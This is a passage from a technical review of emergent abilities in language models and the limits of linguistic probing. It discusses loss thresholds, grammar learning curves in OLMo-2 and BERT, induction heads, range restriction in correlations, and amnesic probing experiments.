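$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

A score of 0 means guessing, and *L* is now the pretraining loss. The second equation is a standard scaling law for models trained on the same number of tokens, where *L*∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove. Putting one into the other gives the size at which the ability appears:

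$$N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

More or better training text lowers the loss at a given size, so a smaller model can cross the threshold. This explains how LLaMA-13B could beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU.

To test the scoring explanation, they rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability the model gave to the right option. This measure has no cut-off, but it too stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, improved earlier. However, a model scores 0.75 on a four-option question by giving every option 25%, and the models did no better than this before the threshold. A model that puts all its confidence in a random option averages 1.5, so it can halve its Brier score just by becoming less confident. Schaeffer and colleagues had shown that LaMDA's multiple-choice jumps disappear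 under the Brier score, and lower confidence might account for some of that smooth improvement.

Du and colleagues used continuous scores only for MMLU and C-Eval. They scored GSM8K by exact match, which could still be responsible for the jump there. The loss threshold of 2.2 also depends on the training text and the tokenizer. Researchers can use such a threshold to predict when an ability will appear, but not to identify what changed inside the model.

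*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that when models are trained with different random seeds on an addition task that tests generalisation to other lengths, their scores form separate better and worse clusters instead of spreading evenly. The clusters remain when the score is the largest loss on any single token, which is a continuous measure. A jump between two model sizes could therefore be partly luck if each size was trained only once.

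A model's architecture can also create a sharp size threshold. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a model can solve only with enough layers, and harder versions require more. This is a counterexample to the idea that all jumps in performance come from how tasks are scored, but it doesn't show that the jumps on MMLU or in arithmetic have the same cause.

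Abrupt changes can also appear in small models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, jump at the same time during training. These measures describe the text a model produces and are far from the abilities in Wei and colleagues' list. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a claimed jump survives changes to the scoring rule, the prompt and the subset of questions, and whether there is a mechanism behind it. Few published claims have undergone all of these checks.

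### Grammar and later abilities in OLMo-2 7B

*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes formal from functional linguistic competence, which offers a way to classify the capabilities that arrive early and late. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and regularities, such as which words can form a valid sentence. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also requires reasoning, factual knowledge and social skills.

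The distinction between formal and functional linguistic abilities is based on evidence from the human brain. A network of areas, usually in the left hemisphere, responds when people read or hear sentences but not when they do arithmetic or logic. Some people who have lost nearly all their language after a stroke can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. Language models have no such division built in, and *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) treats as an open question whether one develops during training.

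Mahowald and colleagues argue that considerable formal competence appears in models the size of BERT and GPT-2 and then levels off near human performance, at least in English. In their example, GPT-2's completion of "The meaning of life is" is grammatical but doesn't make much sense, while those of GPT-3 and GPT-4 are grammatical and coherent. Functional competence improves less consistently with scale, and developers have increasingly relied on further specialised training to improve it.

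In *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026) tracked both kinds of competence across ten checkpoints from one training run of OLMo-2 7B, saved after 1 billion to about 4 trillion tokens. Four of their tests, including Zorro, consist of minimal pairs. Zorro is similar to BLiMP but uses words a six-year-old would know. They also had each checkpoint continue ten short openings, five times each, and used a second model trained on CoLA to rate how acceptable the sentences were.

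| Test | What it involves | Course over training |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP and Zorro | Prefer the grammatical sentence | Rise steeply at around 10 billion tokens |
| Generated text | Write acceptable sentences | Rises steeply between 5 and 13 billion tokens |
| Dyck | Prefer correctly nested brackets | Rises well before the grammar tests |
| Arithmetic | Prefer "36 × 41 = 1476" to "36 × 41 = 1486" | Does not follow the grammar curve |
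| ARC, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, GSM8K | Answer science questions, choose likely continuations, resolve pronouns, solve word problems | Keep improving after the steep rise in grammar |

The change is easy to see in the generated text. After 1 billion tokens, one continuation begins "Are you is you your" and continues as a string of common words. After 3 billion, it contains recognisable phrases that don't fit together, and by 13 billion it is a mostly well-formed anecdote about consulting.

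The minimal-pair tests for arithmetic and grammar use the same scoring, so exact-match scoring cannot explain why their curves differ, though it could still affect the comparison with GSM8K. The study has no checkpoint between 5 and 13 billion tokens, so it can't show how abruptly acceptable prose appears within that range.

To compare the curves, Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier fitted an S-shaped function to each score *y*, with *x* as the logarithm of the number of tokens:

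$$y = y_{\min} + \frac{y_{\max}-y_{\min}}{1+e^{-\beta(x-x_0)}}$$

The value *x*₀ marks the middle of the rise, and β measures its steepness. The researchers then looked for the tests whose values were closest to those of the curve that interested them most, which came from brain scans of 49 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English.

For each small region of the brain, they trained a linear model to predict activity from OLMo's internal vectors. As training progressed, these predictions improved more for the left hemisphere than for the right. This gap widened as scores on BLiMP, Zorro and the generated text rose, and its curve matched the curves for those scores much more closely than the curves for the other tests. The pattern also appeared in two Pythia models, and in French and Chinese, where OLMo's grammar improved later and more slowly because most of its training text was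 English.

This method resembles a linear probe, with brain activity in place of grammatical labels. Its results also level off early, as probing scores do. The gap widened only slightly after the main rise, while scores on knowledge and reasoning kept improving. But two curves that rise together during training need not have a common cause. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier caution against attributing brain predictions to syntax alone, because earlier work found that changing a sentence's meaning affects such predictions more than changing its form.

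*From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) is a related study of Pythia checkpoints. According to Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier, it found that overall brain predictions improved first, formal competence second and functional competence last. The overall quality of brain predictions therefore began to rise before grammar did, unlike the gap between the hemispheres. Both studies support the order found in RoBERTa, but neither identifies what changes inside a model when the later abilities improve.

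### Attention to grammatically related words in BERT

For grammar itself, researchers have found an internal change and tested its effect. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) follows BERT through pretraining. It measures attention instead of using classifier probes, which Saphra, a coauthor, had earlier judged ineffective for studying training.

Each layer of BERT contains several attention heads, which determine how much information a word's vector receives from each of the other words. In a trained model, some heads concentrate on particular grammatical relations. For example, one head might link verbs to their objects, giving "Tim" the most weight when it processes "annoy" in "The cats annoy Tim". Chen and colleagues call this pattern syntactic attention structure. They measure how often a head's strongest connection matches a link in the sentence's dependency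 tree. This measure doesn't require a trained classifier.

The pattern of attention between grammatically linked words formed abruptly during a short period of pretraining, as the loss dropped steeply. Scores on BLiMP rose afterwards. To test whether the pattern contributed to that rise, the researchers trained further models with a penalty for this attention. These models did worse on grammar, and the researchers concluded that the pattern is necessary for grammatical ability to develop.

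The penalty may also have blocked other useful information that passes between linked words, so it doesn't isolate syntax perfectly. The result is still much better evidence than a correlation, because grammar got worse when the penalty changed the structure during training. In the study of 32 finished models, by contrast, the quality of the parse trees that probes recovered barely predicted BLiMP scores. A measure of linguistic structure can help explain a new capability if it changes at the right time and researchers can manipulate it, although the capability it explained here was grammar.

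Suppressing the structure only briefly, early in training, instead produced a better model. Chen and colleagues infer that the structure competes with other useful features during training. More linguistic structure at an early checkpoint therefore does not always mean that the final model will be better.

### Induction heads and learning from the prompt

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports a comparable internal change for an ability that isn't specifically grammatical. The paper describes induction heads, which are attention heads that continue patterns from earlier in the text. If a story has mentioned "Lady Fenwick" and the word "Lady" comes up again, an induction head attends to the earlier "Fenwick" and makes it more likely as the next word.

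In its simplest form, this takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head adds information about the previous word to each word's vector, so the vector for "Fenwick" records that "Lady" came before it. The induction head then looks for a vector that records the current word as the previous one. This works for any repeated sequence, grammatical or not, so a probe for parts of speech would not show that the mechanism had formed.

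In-context learning is a model's use of earlier text in the prompt to improve its later predictions. Olsson and colleagues measured it by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. As Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier recount, induction heads formed during a short phase early in training, when in-context learning also improved sharply.

Olsson and colleagues also removed the induction heads from small trained models, which greatly weakened in-context learning. When they changed the architecture so that induction heads could form in one-layer models, which normally cannot have them, in-context learning improved sharply in these models too. For larger models, their evidence was mainly that induction heads formed at the same time as in-context learning improved.

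Later work has narrowed the claim by distinguishing lower loss late in a text from learning a new task from a few solved examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with heads that encode which task the examples demonstrate. Few-shot performance depended mainly on the second kind, especially in larger models, although many of those heads had started out as induction heads. Induction heads may therefore be a stage in the development of few-shot learning rather than its main mechanism in the finished model.

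Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier suggest that these heads could explain why OLMo learned the bracket task so early. They also point out a simpler possible explanation, that some incorrect sequences contain a pair of neighbouring brackets that never occurs in a correct one. The early rise is consistent with both explanations, so distinguishing between them would require removing the heads.

In-context learning matters to the wider dispute over emergent abilities because Wei and colleagues found many of their jumps with few-shot prompts. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) presents it as one of the main alternative explanations for these abilities. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that some of these abilities break down into memory, linguistic knowledge and working out the task from the examples. A model could therefore improve because it got better at remembering or at working out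 the task, while its linguistic knowledge stayed the same. However, induction heads form early in training, long before a model such as Pythia-2.8B begins to solve logical deduction problems, so their formation cannot determine when the later jumps happen.

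## Why a flat probe score explains little about a new capability

The point about the timing of induction heads applies to grammar too. The case against linguistic probes has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Whatever explains why a capability appears between two checkpoints, or between two model sizes, either changes between them or interacts with something that changes.
2. Linguistic probe scores hardly change over that range.
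3. So what the scores measure does not, by itself, explain why the capability appears.

The first premise, that an unchanged ability doesn't explain an improvement in another, is hard to dispute. If a pupil reads equally well in two school years and her algebra improves, her reading doesn't explain the improvement, even though she needs it for word problems. Zhang and colleagues reasoned this way when they attributed the late gains in language understanding to other forms of knowledge.

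In the second premise, "hardly change" can include changes that matter. If the share of correctly labelled words rises from 97% to 98.5% and errors are independent, the share of 20-word sentences with every word labelled correctly rises from 54% to 74%. That could improve performance on a task that depends on whole sentences. The argument also works only if a flat score means that the model's knowledge has hardly changed either.

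### Four reasons a score can stop rising

| Reason for the plateau | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| The model has learned the property completely | Rare and difficult examples, other probes and minimal-pair tests stop improving as well |
| The labels contain errors | The remaining mistakes fall on words that annotators disagree about, and correcting the labels raises the score |
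| The probe does most of the work | The score is high even on an untrained model or a control task, and the curve rises later with a simpler probe or fewer labels |
| The test is too easy | The score is near 100%, but harder examples of the same property still separate the checkpoints |

Only complete knowledge supports the argument. In the other three cases, the model's grammar could still be improving.

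Label errors put a fixed limit on the score. If 3% of the labels are wrong, a model that knows the grammar perfectly scores about 97%, and so does every later checkpoint. Far more labels can be wrong when software assigns them. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, used a parser to label the tense of sentences, and their labels matched an existing set 89% of the time. A probe that reproduced one set exactly would score 89% on the other.

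A powerful probe can make up for poor vectors. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends judging probes on both accuracy and complexity, since researchers can easily game either one alone. Pruning experiments by Nikoulina and colleagues show the problem. As they deleted parameters, part-of-speech accuracy for words that were frequent in the probe's labelled data stayed almost constant up to about 40% pruning. Accuracy fell sooner for words that were rare in that data, even when they were common in the pretraining text. If a probe's training can compensate for worsening vectors, its accuracy may also fail to show when vectors improve.

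Codelength can help here because it has two parts: the bits needed to describe the probe and the bits needed to correct its errors. Zhang and colleagues found that the description of the probe began to shrink on many tasks once the pretraining corpus was large enough, which suggests that a simpler probe could perform those tasks. The decrease was not consistent across tasks, so they drew no firm conclusion.

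A probe may score perfectly because its test is easy, even if the model's knowledge is incomplete. Reblitz-Richardson also trained separate probes for six kinds of moral content, such as care and fairness. All six reached 100% in their best layer by update 3,000, but each was tested on only 16 examples. Their scores could not rise after that, even if the model improved. Distinguishing an easy test from complete knowledge requires harder examples. In Zhang and colleagues' raw BLiMP scores, increasing the pretraining text from 100 million to 30 billion words added less than 3 points on determiner-noun agreement but almost 19 on island effects. A single average can therefore combine complete and incomplete knowledge.

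### Weak correlations among similar models

Some researchers test the relevance of grammar by correlating probe scores with other scores across models. This test loses power when all the models have nearly the same probe score, a problem statisticians call range restriction.

Suppose that across a wide range of models, good and bad, probe scores correlate with performance on some task at *r*. A researcher then looks only at good models, whose probe scores have a standard deviation *u* times that of the full range. If the relationship is a straight line and the scatter around it stays the same, the correlation among the good models is:

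$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

If both scores are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 over the full range, the line has slope *r* and the variance around it is 1 − *r*². Reducing the standard deviation of the probe scores to *u* doesn't change the slope or the scatter around the line, but it reduces the variance that the line accounts for to *r*²*u*². The correlation is then the square root of the line's share of the total variance, *r*²*u*² / (*r*²*u*² + 1 − *r*²).

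With *r* = 0.7 and *u* = 0.3, the correlation drops to about 0.28. A study would need about 14 models to have an 80% chance of detecting the original correlation at the usual threshold, and nearly 100 to detect the reduced one. A weak correlation among saturated models therefore does not prove that grammar is irrelevant.

The correlation between parse-tree scores and BLiMP accuracy in the 32-model study also happens to be roughly 0.28. This doesn't show that the correlation would be 0.7 in a wider range of models, since finding *u* would require a comparison group that includes much weaker models. But Agarwal and colleagues note that BLiMP accuracy varies too little for their head-word probe to have any predictive power. A narrow spread in the outcome weakens a correlation in the same way.

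Among the best pruned versions of CoVe, the translation-based model, probe scores no longer correlated significantly with loss, with p-values from 0.16 to 0.73 for the four probes. Nikoulina and colleagues suggest that these versions contain more linguistic information than the probe needs. If so, the slope of probe score against loss flattens when loss is low. Restricting the comparison to a narrow range of losses would instead leave the slope unchanged and only make it harder to estimate, so researchers should compare slopes instead of correlations or p-values.

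The formula also supports part of the argument against probes, because a correlation of 0.7 accounts for 49% of the variation in task performance, while a correlation of 0.28 accounts for only 8%. Even if grammar matters a lot across all models, small differences in grammar scores explain little about why one saturated model outperforms another.

### A constant condition can still matter

The strongest reply to the argument is that a constant factor can interact with a changing one, which is the second half of the first premise. Suppose a model answers a question correctly only if it both analyses the sentence correctly and knows the relevant fact. It analyses 95% of sentences correctly throughout training, while the share of facts it knows rises from 10% to 80%. If the two are independent, its accuracy rises from 9.5% to 76%.

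All of that improvement comes from learning facts, so the grammar curve doesn't help predict when it happens. But if grammar had been half as good, accuracy would have risen only from about 5% to 38%. The gain depends on grammar even though grammar never changed. Learning curves can't show this dependence, so testing for it requires damaging the model's grammar and measuring the result.

A model may not need grammar in the form a probe reads. Nikoulina and colleagues trained CoVe with an extra penalty that pushed the angles between the vectors of nearby words towards random values. Some of these models predicted text almost as well as the best ones but had mediocre structural-probe scores. However, the penalty applied to the encoder, while the loss came from the decoder, which may have compensated for the changes. CoVe's input word vectors also stayed fixed. The researchers say they would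 need more experiments to draw a conclusion.

Another reply is that models' knowledge of some grammar keeps improving with more data. Zhang and colleagues report that most of the improvement on islands and filler-gap dependencies comes before 100 million words, but their raw scores for both were still rising between 1 billion and 30 billion words, where most SuperGLUE scores rose fastest. Late-learned grammar could therefore explain part of the SuperGLUE gain. To test this, researchers could sort benchmark questions by the constructions they contain. If grammar does contribute, scores should improve more on questions with long-distance dependencies than on questions about equally obscure facts in simple sentences. The effect is probably small on benchmarks with few such dependencies, but the curves published so far are not enough to settle the question.

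### The labels or the method?

Not every probe levels off early, so Reblitz-Richardson's conclusion that "probing accuracy is the wrong instrument for studying training dynamics," the most sweeping recent criticism, goes further than the evidence. Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of classifier for grammar and for Winograd sentences, and the Winograd score, though noisy, rose much later than the grammar score. Ravulapalli and Chadha's probe for identifying which task belongs to which person clearly succeeded only in the larger Pythia models.

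These cases suggest that flat probe scores explain little mostly because of the labels. Labels for parts of speech and dependency relations describe sentences and were not designed to track arithmetic or logical deduction. The score of a probe for an intermediate result, such as the digit carried in an addition, would be more likely to change when the capability appears.

Labels close to the capability create a different problem. A probe that predicts the final answer to an addition will probably improve as the model gets better at addition, but we learn little more from this than from the test score. The most useful labels describe an intermediate step the model might take, and researchers then have to show that the model takes it.

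### Information that a task does not need

Even a probe score that rises just as a new capability appears would not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Ravichander and colleagues tested this by training networks on a task that could not require a particular linguistic property.

The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers took sentence pairs from MNLI and kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Since tense was always the same, it could not help a network choose between the three answers. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equal number of mixed-tense pairs. They then froze the networks and trained probes to distinguish past from present in new sentences. No word that revealed tense appeared in both the probe's training and test data, so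 the probe could not succeed by memorising such words.

For a recurrent network that averages its word vectors, the probe scored 82.8% after training on past-tense pairs and 82.9% after mixed training, where random guessing would score 50%. Probes for whether the subject or object was singular gave similar results. Some present-tense sentences probably remained in the past-tense set because the parser mislabelled them, but they are unlikely to explain such a close match.

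Most of the tense information came from GloVe, the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the researchers used random word vectors instead, the two scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, which were still above chance and almost equal.

Researchers used an artificial task so that they knew what information it required. The network received two strings of letters and had to decide whether both began with the same letter, "a" or "b". The researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, so it carried no information about the answer. A probe could still detect "c" well above chance. Networks with smaller vectors encoded it less clearly, although they did the main task equally well. Larger models may therefore get higher probe scores partly because they can store information the task doesn't require.

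Ravichander and colleagues point out that a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one. If no suitable probe can find a property, the model is unlikely to depend on it, but a successful probe does not show whether the model depends on the property it finds.

The study did not include transformers, and its networks learned a single narrow task. In language modelling, by contrast, tense, number and part of speech all help to predict the next word, so it would be surprising if a language model made no use of them. The result applies more directly to a new capability such as arithmetic, which a model might perform without using much of the grammatical information in its vectors.

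### Removing the information

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) use a probe to find and delete a property in a model's vectors, then measure how much worse the model's predictions become.

The deletion is easiest to see with a single direction. If a linear probe has weights *w*, the researcher removes from each vector *h* the part that lies along *w*:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

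The product *w* · *h′* is then zero for every word, so this probe can no longer tell the labels apart. A new probe may still succeed using another direction, so the researcher trains one and removes its directions too. This repeats until the latest probe does no more than one percentage point better than always choosing the most common label. For a property with several labels, each round removes one direction per label.

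Removing any large part of a vector could hurt predictions, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. A property counts as important only if deleting it does more damage than this control. As a second control, they gave the correct label back to the model and retrained its output layer to see whether losing the property had caused the damage.

The table shows their results for BERT's final vectors when it predicts hidden words, as in pretraining. All figures are percentages.

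| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Words predicted, intact | Words predicted, random directions removed | Words predicted, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 84.4 | 31.8 | 57.0 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 78.3 | 13.2 | 57.0 | 24.7 | 6.0 |
| Named entities | 90.7 | 86.1 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 59.3 | 57.7 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
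| End of a phrase | 83.2 | 58.5 | 57.7 | 57.3 | 56.2 |
| Grammatical relations | 71.2 | 11.4 | 57.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Probes detect the 12 parts of speech and phrase boundaries with similar accuracy. But deleting part-of-speech information lowers BERT's word-prediction accuracy by more than 20 points beyond the random control, while deleting information about either phrase boundary lowers it by about one point or less. When the input included the word BERT had to predict, deleting phrase-boundary information slightly improved its accuracy.

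The result for grammatical relations is uninformative because the procedure removed practically everything in the vector. With the words visible, removing random directions caused an 82-point drop, nearly as large as the 87-point drop that led Elazar and colleagues to conclude that these relations are important.

They also report that probe accuracy does not correlate with importance (p = 0.871). That comparison has only six data points, so even a correlation of 0.8 would not have been significant. The importance measure also doesn't subtract the random control. Subtracting the control raises the rank correlation from about zero to 0.58 with visible words, and gives 0.26 with hidden ones. The phrase boundaries are better evidence because they show directly that a property can be easy to decode and nearly useless to the layer that makes the prediction.

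#### Which words and which layers depend on grammar

Deleting part-of-speech information from BERT hurts its predictions of function words far more than its predictions of nouns. Its accuracy at predicting hidden determiners fell from 82% to 17%, and for conjunctions it fell from 78% to 4%. For nouns it fell only from 43% to 34%, and random deletion accounted for about half of that drop. BERT often replaced function words with content words, such as "and" with "rotate". Part-of-speech information may therefore matter much more for producing fluent sentences than for recalling the name that answers a trivia question.

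The layer where a property matters most can also differ from the layer where a probe reads it best. When words were masked, removing part-of-speech information did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could read that information accurately only towards the last layers. Removing information about phrase boundaries did the most damage in layers 5 to 7. BERT may use phrase boundaries in those layers and no longer depend on them by the final layer.

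Amnesic probing removes only the information a linear probe can find. When Elazar and colleagues deleted part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, later layers recovered much of it. A model may therefore still use a property even if deleting it doesn't hurt performance. A drop in performance doesn't prove that the model uses the property either, because the removed directions may also have carried other information.

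#### Across checkpoints

Zhang and colleagues suggested using amnesic probing to find out what drives the late gains that their study could not explain. The original amnesic probing experiments examined one fully trained BERT, so they show what information that model needs but not why any ability appeared when it did. Even if deleting grammatical information made arithmetic much worse, that result would fit the earlier example in which grammar was necessary and constant.

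Repeating the deletion at checkpoints before and after a capability appears would be more informative. If grammar were equally decodable at both checkpoints but removing it did much more damage at the later one, the model would have begun to rely on information it already had. This would support Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that models encode linguistic features before they can use them. The experiment would need a continuous measure, such as the probability of the correct answer, because if the model scores zero before the capability appears, the deletion cannot lower its accuracy.

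The experiment would also need the random control at every checkpoint, because the same deletion may remove more non-grammatical information as the vectors change. To show that greater reliance on grammar caused the capability, researchers would have to prevent or delay that reliance during training, as they did with syntactic attention structure in BERT.
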